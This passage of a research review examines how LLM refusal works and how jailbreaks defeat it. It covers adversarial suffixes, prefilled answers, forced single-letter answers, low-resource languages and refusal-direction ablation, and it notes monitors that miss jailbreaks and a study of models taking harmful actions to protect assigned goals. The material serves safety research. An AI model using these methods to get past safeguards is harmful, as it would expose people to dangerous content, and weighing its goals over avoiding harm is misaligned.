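The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover, using 256 harmful requests, many of them paired with the start of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. The success rate of suffixes fell from 65.6 to 19.0 percent on one collection of requests and from 36.5 to 18.4 percent on another. The training helped more when the researchers began a harmful answer for the model. With five tokens supplied, success fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines this method, which the next section covers.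 The larger drop is not surprising, because the training examples closely resembled this test. But the suffixes that still worked also fit the finding that suffixes do more than make the model begin its answer agreeably.

Newer training methods can suppress more of an unsafe answer beyond its opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe answers in three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged one. A suffix that controls only the opening should therefore carry over less well on a model trained in stages, whatever the severity of the request, though the comparison did not involve suffixes.

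### When the model may answer only with a letter

An ordinary instruction can suppress refusal too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each model got every question in two forms, once with the options and a demand for a single letter, and once as an open question. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice form, even for questions they usually refused in the open form. On such questions, adding the demand for a letter lowered Llama's probability of beginning with its usual refusal word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice left much of the refusal in place.

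The activations also changed. At layer 11 of Llama, the usually refused questions had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when open-ended and about 0.035 when multiple-choice. Harmless questions had a cosine of about 0.03. Asking for a letter therefore removed nearly all of the difference in cosine between hazardous and harmless questions in all three fields. Adversarial suffixes carry over between requests in a similar way, but this effect required no search for a string.

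Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters in Llama, the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, still far below the 0.5 without the instruction. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. In Qwen, refusal did not return. The timing in Llama also fits the proposal poorly, because the cosine was already low at layer 11, while the model settled on a letter at layers 15 to 18 and the ten heads are in still later layers. Something about the demand for a letter seems to weaken refusal before the competition starts.

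That earlier effect could be crowding out, but nobody has measured how much the question contributes to the template tokens in the two forms. The instruction also came before the question, so it may instead have changed the activations at the question's tokens. The questions are also less extreme than their topics suggest. Plainly harmful requests had a cosine of 0.34, about three times that of the open questions, so demanding a letter might not be enough to get an answer to the harmful requests.

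### Suffixes as meaningful features

The strings found by search look like noise to people but may be meaningful to the model. *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that suffixes learned from harmless examples of list-style answers also made Llama-2 comply with harmful requests, whereas suffixes for poems barely did. With some suffixes learned from harmful examples, answers to harmless questions took on a recognisable style, such as that of a computer program. On this view, a suffix carries over from mild to severe requests because it triggers a style of answer that suits any request.

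This view is largely compatible with crowding out. It describes what a suffix adds, while the dominance score measures how much of the total that addition makes up. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's final activation for a request plus suffix with its activations for each alone. With the poem suffix, the correlation was 0.95 with the request and 0.54 with the suffix. With the list suffix, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.78, respectively. Both suffixes reliably set the style of harmless answers, so to prevent refusal, a suffix had to outweigh the request as well as have a meaning.

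These figures come from suffixes made of learned vectors, which no one could type as text, and a correlation between final activations is a cruder measure than dominance. The difference between lists and poems could also come from how they begin. A list starts with a number, and few refusals do. That may matter more than the rest of the format in a model whose safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that plain instructions about style had much lower dominance than suffixes found by search, so a request for a format does not normally displace everything else.

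### How completely the request disappears

Since even the strongest suffixes fail on many requests, something about the request must still get through, or reach the answer by another route.

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) calculated how much each attention head in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B added along the refusal direction during several kinds of successful attack, including suffixes. The attacks suppressed certain heads in the early layers, and suppressing eight of these heads without any attack raised compliance from 0 to over 95 percent. Other heads, in the middle layers, kept adding to the refusal direction while the attacks succeeded, so successful attacks do not remove every sign of harm.

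Leong and colleagues, by contrast, found that successful attacks greatly weakened the signs of harm at the template tokens. Both results can be right, because they measured the whole activation, where the rest can outweigh a few active heads. It is also uncertain how much the active heads reveal about the request. These heads responded even more strongly to the attack text than to harmful requests alone, so they may partly be detecting the attack itself. A signal that the text looks suspicious would be the same for a scam and a weapon, so it would not make a suffix harder to transfer to severe requests.

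Crowding out also cannot be the only way such strings work. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports successful attacks in which the string came before the request and attention at most layers stayed on the request. A string in that position can change the activations at the request's tokens, which a suffix cannot do. It could make the request look harmless to the model, in which case attending to the request would not lead it to refuse.

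### One mechanism or many

Pushing and crowding out have different effects when refusal mechanisms are separate, which matters for the three accounts of refusal. In the previous section's example, a push along the fraud direction had no effect on the weapon score if the two directions were at right angles. But if a suffix cuts the request's contribution to a tenth and adds nothing to either score, a fraud score of 6 falls to 0.6 and a weapon score of 9 falls to 0.9, whatever the angle between the directions. The same would hold for any number of separate mechanisms, as long as they all depend on what the template tokens gather.

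Universal suffixes are therefore weaker evidence for a single mechanism than they seemed to be. Crowding out does not weaken the ablation results, because researchers removed a direction from the activations without adding any text. It also does not support the harm-specific account, because it would look the same under all three accounts.

If a suffix only partly crowds out the request, the request's severity and category can still affect whether the suffix works. In tests by Wertheizer and colleagues, suffixes did somewhat better on requests from the category they came from, which could not happen if they displaced the request completely. What remains of the request may activate a mechanism for weapons but not one for fraud, or may activate a shared mechanism only when the request is severe.

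Researchers can therefore learn more about refusal from suffixes that work while leaving the request's contribution largely intact, because these have to act on refusal more directly. If such a suffix, found on fraud requests, also worked on weapons requests, the two kinds of refusal would have to share more than the tokens through which the request arrives. The 1,200 suffixes on Gemma already have success rates for all 741 requests, so sorting them by dominance and comparing how well they transfer between categories would need little new data.

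## Whether the model registers harm and its severity apart from refusal

A model may refuse in two steps, first registering that a request is harmful and then turning that information into a refusal. If an adversarial input breaks only the second step, the model can register a weapon request as much worse than a scam and still answer both. This would explain why inputs found on mild requests also work on severe ones, but only if the model represents harm and refusal at least partly separately.

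### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last of the template tokens that follow it. They chose these positions because chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

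They computed two centres at each position, one from the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and one from the activations for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which centre was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes. None of the requests contained a jailbreak.

| Mistake | At the last token of the request | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
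| Answering a harmful request | Closer to harmful requests | Closer to answered requests |
| Refusing a harmless request | Closer to harmless requests | Closer to refused requests |

Activations therefore grouped by harm at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the model may have misjudged the harm by the last template token. In that case, the activations there would still group by harm as the model assesses it.

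To rule this out, the researchers altered the activations. They computed a harmfulness direction with the same subtraction of averages that gives the refusal direction, but at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by refusals alone. They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer for a harmless request was "No", a word typical of refusals.

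| Request | Change to the activations | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | None | No |
| Making a cake | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Making a cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Making a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Making a bomb | Harmfulness direction reversed | No |
| Making a bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

The harmfulness direction seems to change the model's assessment of the request, because it moves the answer away from the refusing word when the request is harmless. The refusal direction is harder to interpret, but it probably promotes words like "No" directly, since it is unlikely to have made bomb-making look harmless to the model. If so, the cake result is less informative than it looks, because a push towards "No" could hide a change in the model's assessment. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

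Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm signal. Some of that signal may predate safety training. The blog post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions from late in pretraining steer the finished chat model modestly, while those from later training stages steer it much more. Sparse autoencoder studies, covered in the next section, also separate harm from refusal.

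### Which step do attacks break?

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions during three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks affected different steps.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | Remains | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Remains |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

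Only the persona attack fits the idea that the model registers the harm but fails to act on it. The rewriting attack is hard for any simple account to explain, because the model answered even though its activations still pointed towards refusal.

The choice of layer may explain this. These measurements come from layer 27, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly at right angles. The two are most alike, and so hardest to separate, around layer 12. In the replication described earlier, the direction whose removal best stopped refusal in this model also came from layer 12. Some of the separation in later layers may arise because those layers prepare the wording of the answer after earlier layers have largely determined whether the model will refuse.

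In all three attacks, some harm signal appeared while the model was writing its answer, though it was weaker for the code attack. The model can apparently register that its text is harmful and continue writing it. Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both directions together on harmful inputs, which cut average attack success on Llama to less than a quarter. The training also included examples of refusals, so linking the two directions may not explain the whole drop. Chua and colleagues did not test suffixes.

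### The same request in another language

Translation is another way to separate registering harm from refusing, because it changes how often a model refuses but mostly preserves the request's meaning. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of training text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9 percent in six with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. They refused only about 10 percent of harmless requests in those six languages.

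The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the models rarely refused. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than in English, but usually higher than harmless ones.

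A refusal threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 5. A harmful request scores 6 in English but 4 in Swahili, and a harmless Swahili request scores 1. The model answers both Swahili requests because both score below 5, even though the harmful one scores higher. The results of adding the direction are consistent with this: it restored many refusals, and requests in low-resource languages needed a larger addition.

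Aziz and colleagues then used a classifier to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, the refusal rate rose to 67.2 percent for harmful requests and was 12.7 percent for harmless ones. On Gemma, 93.7 percent of the remaining failures occurred because the classifier labelled a harmful request harmless. On Qwen, 67.8 percent occurred even though the classifier had labelled the request harmful and the method had added the direction, so only Qwen's failures look mainly like failures to act on harm rather than to detect it.

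The title also distinguishes too sharply between action and representation. The direction came from the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. A low score there could mean that the refusal signal is too weak, but it doesn't show how well the model registered the harm at the tokens of the request itself.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) raised a different objection, that the harmless requests may have been too easy to recognise. They trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) on English requests and tested them in nine other languages. In one test, the harmful and harmless requests came from unrelated sources. The other used XSTest, whose harmless questions sound harmful. The table gives the AUC for five of the languages on a Qwen model.

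| Language | Unrelated sources | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The drop was much larger in the low-resource languages, and in Amharic the probe did little better than guessing. Poor translation doesn't fully explain the drop, because the Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored about equally well when translated back into English. But that check could miss the loss of a single important word. For example, a question about killing a computer process stops being harmless if the translation uses a verb that applies only to living things.

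*Minionese* also used a fairly demanding test, pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and length. Probes still separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.85 in languages such as Turkish and Hindi, where models often complied, but were close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. So models seem to register harm without refusing in some languages, and to barely register it in others.

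### Answers begun on the model's behalf

An attacker who controls the start of the answer can leave the request unchanged. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a study from July 2026, began answers with "Sure, here is" and let four small models continue. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100 to 3 percent. A probe at the last token of the prompt still gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model answered, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The probe flagged all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones.

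This perfect result depends on the attack leaving the prompt intact. The planted words come after the prompt, so the activations that the probe reads are identical with and without the attack. The result shows that the model strongly registers harm in plainly worded requests, but it could not have shown any effect of the attack. The harmless requests were also easy to tell from the harmful ones. On XSTest, the same probe flagged 12 percent of the harmless questions and gave the harmful ones an average score of only 0.49.

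The study's interventions help explain why the model does not act on the harm signal. Adding the harmfulness direction over the first half of the answer restored refusal to 42 percent, while adding it over the second half restored it to only 6 percent, even at double strength. Using the whole difference between the model's refusing and complying activations restored refusal to 74 percent on new requests, while a random change of the same size restored none.

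In another test, the author stopped the early part of the answer from attending to the planted words, which raised refusal from 3 to 24 percent. The same change to a base model, which has had no safety training, cut harmful content from 64 to 25 percent. Much of the attack's power therefore comes from a language model's general tendency to continue a text as it began, so the model can comply without anything suppressing the harm signal.

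### Does the result hold for suffixes?

The result must hold at the request's own tokens, because a suffix cannot change the activations there, including any information they contain about severity. It need not hold at the last template token, where the probe was applied.

*Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that in jailbreaks that a probe at the final token missed, the harm score was high at the harmful request but collapsed by the end of the prompt. Taking the highest score at any position caught every jailbreak on all three models, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt. Monitors built on internal activations therefore need more than a change of probe position to catch these jailbreaks without false positives.

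The collapse fits the finding by Ben-Tov and colleagues that requests contribute very little to the last template token when a suffix succeeds. Under such a suffix, the model registers harm at the request's tokens, but little of that information reaches the tokens where refusal forms, so even a severe request can fail to trigger refusal.

### Degrees of severity in behaviour

A signal that distinguished only harmful from harmless could produce all of these results. Gondil provides some evidence on whether refusal comes in degrees. The study gave four large models the 300 requests, whose levels track how obvious the harm is, in three wordings each. Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent, which Gondil takes as a sign of sharp transitions. But with three wordings, the rate can normally only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so almost no rates would fall in that range even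 if the transitions were gradual.

The number of requests with mixed results across wordings is more informative. It was 75 on GPT-5.2, 32 to 38 on two Claude models and 18 on Llama 3.1 405B, so most requests were treated the same in every wording. A yes-or-no harm signal would explain this, but so would a graded signal with a threshold, if most requests fall well above or below the threshold.

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared the severity of 1,250 prompts with that of the answers from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1. Annotators graded prompts and answers separately on a four-level scale, covering hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61 percent of cases, equally severe in 36 percent and more severe in 3 percent. Most of the 36 percent were safe prompts with safe answers.

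The published rates imply that 854 of the prompts were harmful to some degree. Of these, 745 got a safe answer, 91 got an answer at least as severe as the prompt, and only 18 got something in between. This split looks more like the result of a yes-or-no decision than a graded one. However, prompts at the lowest harmful level left no room for an answer in between. The scale also grades how harmful a text is, which may differ from how much harm would follow if the model fulfilled the request. For example, a calm request for help poisoning a water supply could contain very little violent language.

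Severity clearly has a graded effect when a model has to weigh it explicitly. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, repeatedly asked Qwen2.5-32B which of two harmful actions was more severe. They then gave each harm j a position vⱼ on a severity scale, so that the probability of the model judging j worse than k is

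1 / (1 + e^−(vⱼ − vₖ)).

For example, if j is 2 units above k, the model should judge j worse 88 percent of the time. The fitted order agreed with the model's judgement on 98 percent of pairs and broadly followed the intended stakes.

Jaipersaud and Creager next made the model choose between doing something harmful and losing a goal. They predicted its preference by adding the effect of the goal's importance to the effect of the harm's severity, and this explained more than half of the variation in new combinations of goal and harm. Under this formula, a given increase in severity shifts the preference towards refusing by the same amount whatever the goal. But the prompts spelled out both options and asked for a decision, which a user's request doesn't do, so the model may use severity here and ignore it when deciding whether to answer someone. The measurements also came from the scores of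 the possible answers, so they don't show where severity is represented inside the model.

### Degrees of severity in activations

The evidence from activations is more limited. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish five severity levels with an accuracy of about 0.915 from the activations of a text encoder that had not been trained on severity. A text encoder represents texts but does not answer requests. The paper's explanation is that such models learn to represent emotional intensity from ordinary text. Representing emotional intensity would help distinguish the severity of threats and abuse, but it would help much less with a politely worded question about nerve gas.

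*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* connects degrees of harm to refusal more directly. With a weaker opening, "I understand you're asking", the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. The harm score distinguished the refused requests from the answered ones with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, while the length of the request and the number of alarming words did no better than chance. The strength of the harm signal therefore seems to matter when the decision is close. The estimate is rough because there were only 70 requests. The study also did not hold topic, formality or severity fixed, so the requests with higher scores may have been more severe or just more clearly harmful.

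Probe scores can also hide differences in severity. A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless requests learns to score every harmful request near 1, so a scam request and a weapon request could both score 0.98 even if their activations differed greatly. Similar scores may therefore result from the probe's training rather than from how the model represents severity.

### Is severity flattened before refusal?

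A graded signal probably reaches the refusal decision, but it seems to reflect how clearly harmful a request sounds more than how much damage it would do. Softer wording lowered refusal scores in Karne's experiment, and grammar affects refusal too. Training that rewards every correct refusal equally does little to tie the refusal signal to severity. Models most likely represent severity to some extent but largely reduce it to a yes or no when deciding whether to refuse. No study has yet measured severity both before and after that decision.

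To settle this question, experimenters would use the families of requests proposed earlier, which differ in severity but hardly in wording. For each request, they would measure the model's activation along the harmfulness direction at the last token of the request, and along the refusal direction at the last template token. They would measure at layers where shifting activations along these directions changes the model's behaviour.

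| As severity rises, harm position | Refusal position | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Severity reaches the refusal decision |
| Rises | Stays level | The model registers severity but flattens it before refusing |
| Stays level | Stays level | The harmfulness direction contains only a yes or no |
| Stays level | Rises | Severity reaches refusal by another route |

A direction derived from harmful and harmless requests might not capture severity even if the model represents it elsewhere. The experimenters should also train a probe on human severity ratings and test it on topics absent from its training. They could then add the probe's direction to mild requests in small steps. If the refusal position rose with each step, severity would have a graded effect on refusal. If it soon levelled off, further increases in severity would have little effect on refusal.

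The result would also predict how suffixes transfer. If the refusal position stays the same as severity rises, a suffix barely strong enough for a scam request should also work on a weapon request. If the position rises with severity, the threshold model predicts that the same suffix will fail on the weapon request.

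## Parts of refusal that differ between harms

A suffix found on a scam request may fail on a weapon request because the weapon request lies further along the refusal direction, or because refusing it also involves something specific to weapons. Removing one direction stops most refusals, but that direction is an average over many harms and could hide components specific to one harm. Researchers have looked for these components by computing a direction for each kind of request and by splitting activations into smaller features. Some studies sort requests by the topic of the harm and others by the reason for refusing or how the request is framed, but none sorts them by severity.

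### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of request in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six kinds involved harm or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four were requests that a model cannot properly answer, for example because it has no body or the question leaves out essential information. The last kind came from XSTest, a test for mistaken refusals. They computed each direction from 32 requests of that kind and 32 harmless ones.

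In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Chance in the choice of requests does not explain why the directions differ, because separate samples of the same kind of request produced directions with an average cosine above 0.95.

Most of the low cosines are between harmful requests and unanswerable ones. Four of the 11 kinds are harms or policy violations from a single collection, SorryBench: hate speech, crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice. The cosines among these four ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. The directions for hate speech and crimes were the most similar of any pair.

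Even these cosines may be partly due to the source of the requests. The harmless requests came mostly from another collection, WildGuardMix, so a direction for SorryBench requests also captures any difference in style between the two collections. Comparing two directions for unsafe requests suggests that the source matters. The direction for CoCoNot's unsafe requests had cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with the directions for the four kinds of unanswerable request, which also came from CoCoNot. The direction for WildGuardMix's unsafe requests had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the same four.

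The directions also seem to depend more on the reason for refusing than on the topic. Each of the 11 kinds of refusal covered many topics, so topic alone could not have separated them. Joad and colleagues rewrote requests to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then recomputed the directions and added them to Gemma. In the clearest case, refusals that cited the model's own limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites changed the stated reason in only four to seven more cases, and two had no measurable effect. The typical cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that fraud and weapons have different refusal mechanisms.

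### Adding a direction and removing it

Adding any of the 11 directions at full strength made Gemma refuse more than 90 percent of both harmful and harmless requests. The effects look nearly identical partly because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100 percent. At moderate strength, the four directions for unanswerable requests made Gemma refuse 38 to 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 56 to 82 percent for the other seven.

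The wording of the refusals differed more. When the direction came from requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 of Gemma's test refusals cited its limitations as an AI. For example, when asked how to steal from an old lady, it replied that it could not perform actions in the real world. All 25 refusals cited safety or ethics when the direction came from requests about inappropriate topics.

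Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to cause refusal, while removing it tests whether refusal depends on it. Removal is more relevant to suffixes, because a suffix has to stop a refusal that the model would otherwise produce. Removal is also more sensitive to errors in the direction. Suppose refusal depends on a direction d, and the estimated direction has a cosine of c with d. Adding an amount a of the estimated direction adds ac along d, so researchers can make up for a low cosine by adding more. They can't make a similar adjustment with removal, which leaves 1 − c² of the component along d when an activation lies along d.

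| Cosine with d | Amount needed to add 5 along d | Share of d left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 8.3 | 64% |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 99% |

With a cosine of 0.4, the estimated direction can cause refusal when added but hardly affect it when removed. Different directions could therefore all show this pattern even if the model had only one refusal mechanism.

### Which removals stop refusal

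Joad and colleagues removed each direction in turn and counted how many of a model's refusals disappeared. They pooled requests of all 11 kinds, of which Qwen had refused 232 and Gemma 227. Removing the hate-speech direction stopped only 6.5 percent of Qwen's refusals. In their main results, removing a direction they describe as a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 87 percent of refusals in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama and 81 percent in Gemma. They conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a substantial component.

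The comparison is complicated because, according to the appendix, the 87 percent for Qwen comes from a direction built from a curated sample of WildGuardMix alone, while the 70 and 81 percent come from the best of five samples restricted to short questions with terse refusals. Plain mixtures, with three requests of each kind, did much worse on average. The table shows the appendix's figures for the percentage of refusals stopped by removing each direction.

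| Requests used for the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| XSTest | 91.8 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| WildGuardMix, ordinary sample | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| WildGuardMix, curated sample | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |
| Three of each kind, average of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Short questions with terse refusals, average of five samples | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |

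The Llama figures may be too high. They come from requests that a small Qwen model had refused, and Llama may have answered some of those without any removal.

The two WildGuardMix directions come from the same collection, yet removing one stopped 2 percent of Gemma's refusals and removing the other stopped 76 percent. The choice of harmless requests may matter more here than the kind of harm, which is unlikely to explain the gap. The curated direction and all the mixed ones used the same 32 harmless requests, while the directions for single kinds of harm used others. Petrov's results, described earlier, also showed that the choice of harmless requests can determine whether a direction controls refusal. Recomputing the hate-speech direction with the curated harmless requests would be an easy check. Without that check, the low figures for single kinds of harm are not good evidence of separate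 mechanisms.

The choice of direction also explains why two results seem to conflict. Joad and colleagues report elsewhere that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, although removing the ordinary WildGuardMix direction did almost nothing to Gemma. They do not specify which safety direction they used, but the curated one fits best, since removing it stopped 96 percent of Gemma's refusals on safety and policy grounds. With the safety direction removed, the three models still refused 11 to 49 percent of the unanswerable requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. Refusals unrelated to harm therefore seem to have some mechanisms of their own, which is consistent with what Wang and colleagues found when they instructed a model to refuse.

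The 6.5 percent is a share of all refusals, so it does not show whether removing the hate-speech direction stops refusals of hate speech more often than refusals of fraud, which would be more useful to know. It corresponds to 15 refusals, and the published breakdown implies that five of them concerned unanswerable requests. That leaves at most ten that concerned hate speech, out of perhaps 20 hate-speech requests in the pool.

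A suffix found on hate speech can also reduce refusal without acting along the hate-speech direction. The search keeps any change that lowers the chance of refusal, so it can find the component that refusal depends on even when an average over 32 requests misses it. The removal results help show what a suffix has to overcome, but they don't predict how often it will work on other harms.

### Shared features and harm-specific ones

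Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied requests in seven categories of harm, including fraud, physical harm, child abuse and adult content, each with a refusal rate above 80 percent. For each category, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features with the greatest estimated effect on refusal. All seven categories shared seven of their 20 features in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B.

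The researchers then suppressed either the common features or the rest of a category's 20 features. In every category, suppressing the common features led to more harmful answers than suppressing the other features, even those identified for the category being tested. On Llama, suppressing only the category's other features had little effect.

The category-specific features still contribute to refusal, apparently by activating the common ones. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the category-specific features, the activation of the common features fell by 48 percent on Gemma and 51 percent on Llama. Suppressing a random set 100 times as large reduced it by only 5 and 19 percent. Suppressing the category-specific features also lowered the probability that the answer would begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal, much more than suppressing the random set did. Many of the category-specific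 features responded to particular harmful words in the request, while the common ones were most active at the template tokens.

This arrangement resembles the looser harm-specific account described earlier, in which separate detectors write to a shared direction. On that account, a suffix that suppresses the shared features should work across harms. Yeo and colleagues tested readable suffixes, such as ones that presented the request as fictional, because meaningless strings had not worked on their models. The suffixes lowered the activation of the shared features by 72 percent on Gemma and 35 percent on Llama. Where a suffix had already suppressed these features strongly, also suppressing the category-specific ones had little further effect.

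Reworded requests gave similar results. When a disguised harmful request succeeded, the common features were 73 percent less active in Gemma and 40 percent less active in Llama than for a blunt version of the same request. When the disguise failed, the reductions were only 18 and 10 percent. The category-specific features also weakened in successful attacks, by 49 percent in Gemma and 10 percent in Llama. Some disguises may therefore make the harm harder for the model to recognise, as well as preventing refusal.

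However, the method favours shared features. Yeo and colleagues considered only the ten features in each layer that were most similar to the overall refusal direction, so they could have missed an important feature specific to weapons. They also multiplied the chosen features by a negative number, which reverses them instead of just removing them. Reversing a feature can push a model towards compliance even if ordinary refusal does not depend on that feature. They also treated features as specific if they were not common to all seven categories, so some of these features belonged to several harms.

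Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, and found about 880 features that ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds of refusal. But sparse autoencoders activate relatively few features at any one token, and the researchers looked at only one token per request, so many of the 1,000 may never have been active. Those features would have tied at zero, and the way the software orders ties could have produced much of the overlap. The researchers' steering test is better evidence, because it used only the ten highest-ranked features for each kind of refusal, and adding them caused refusal much more reliably than adding random features.

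A model can also represent a topic without using it to decide whether to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that ten harm categories were already easy to distinguish after the first layer, with an average AUC of 0.903, and became moderately easier in later layers. Much of this information probably comes directly from the words of the request, so a feature for weapons could reflect vocabulary. Only an intervention can show whether the feature contributes to refusal.

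### What remains after removing the shared part

Park and colleagues tested harm-specific components more directly. They wrote pairs of requests that shared a topic and sentence form but differed in intent, such as growing illegal cannabis and growing tomatoes indoors. For each of 11 harm categories, they used 100 pairs to compute a harm direction at the last token of the request. They then computed a general direction from pairs covering all the categories. Using the same formula as in ablation, they removed the part of each category's direction that lay along the general one, which left a remainder at right angles to the general direction.

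The researchers added these remainders to harmless requests in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first asked the models whether the request could cause harm, using Zhao and colleagues' test. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in every model. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the others had little effect. The order of the categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

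The remainders could also cause refusal, but less consistently. On Qwen, the hate remainder raised the share of harmless requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but caused refusal in only 1.0 percent of cases. The illegal activity remainder raised that share by only 5.1 points, but caused refusal in 7.1 percent of cases. Different harms therefore have their own components that can affect refusal, and a component's effect on harm judgements does not determine its effect on refusal.

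Park and colleagues also added each remainder at a single layer, where it was at right angles to the general harm direction, and measured the activations in later layers. Most of the remainders increased similarity to the general direction more than random directions did. A weapon-specific component could therefore work mainly by strengthening a shared signal later in the model. If so, a suffix that suppressed the shared signal late enough would still work on weapon requests, but one that acted earlier might not.

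These experiments only added components, so they show that a harm-specific component can contribute to refusal, but not that refusal of that harm depends on it. To test that, researchers could remove the weapons component and see whether a suffix that had narrowly failed on a weapons request then succeeded. If it did, and the same removal didn't help suffixes succeed on fraud requests, the result would strongly favour the mixed account.

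### Several directions that can each stop refusal

Other researchers have looked for multiple components without sorting requests by harm. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which found the five-dimensional cones, also searched for directions that met its stricter test of independence, which requires that removing one direction not affect the other. It found several, each independent of the usual refusal direction and of all the earlier ones. Removing each of them produced harmful answers more often than removing a random direction, though the effect was weaker for directions found later.

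Removing several independent directions together suppressed refusal better than removing one. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them was more effective than removing the usual direction. Removing several of the usual directions, taken from different layers, gave no such improvement. This difference is hard to explain if the independent directions are just imprecise copies of one another. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) also reports that removing multiple directions suppresses refusal better than removing one.

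To check that inputs can affect these optimised directions, the researchers looked for suffixes that suppressed the first independent direction. The suffixes greatly reduced its presence in the activations and worked on 36 percent of requests. But the suffixes were also selected for producing agreeable answers, so suppressing the direction may not be the only reason they worked.

The researchers optimised all the independent directions for the same purpose on mixed requests and did not report results by category, so the directions do not necessarily correspond to different harms. One direction might matter for fraud and another for weapons, or all of them might contribute to every refusal. In a related test, choosing the best of a few directions for each request worked better than repeatedly sampling answers with one direction removed, so the best direction seems to vary between requests.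 Sorting those results by harm would show whether topic explains the variation.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked instead at what further safety training changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a large set of jailbreaks, which cut its average harmfulness score from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear formula relating its activations before and after training. They extracted perpendicular directions from this formula, ordered by how much training had changed the activations along each one.

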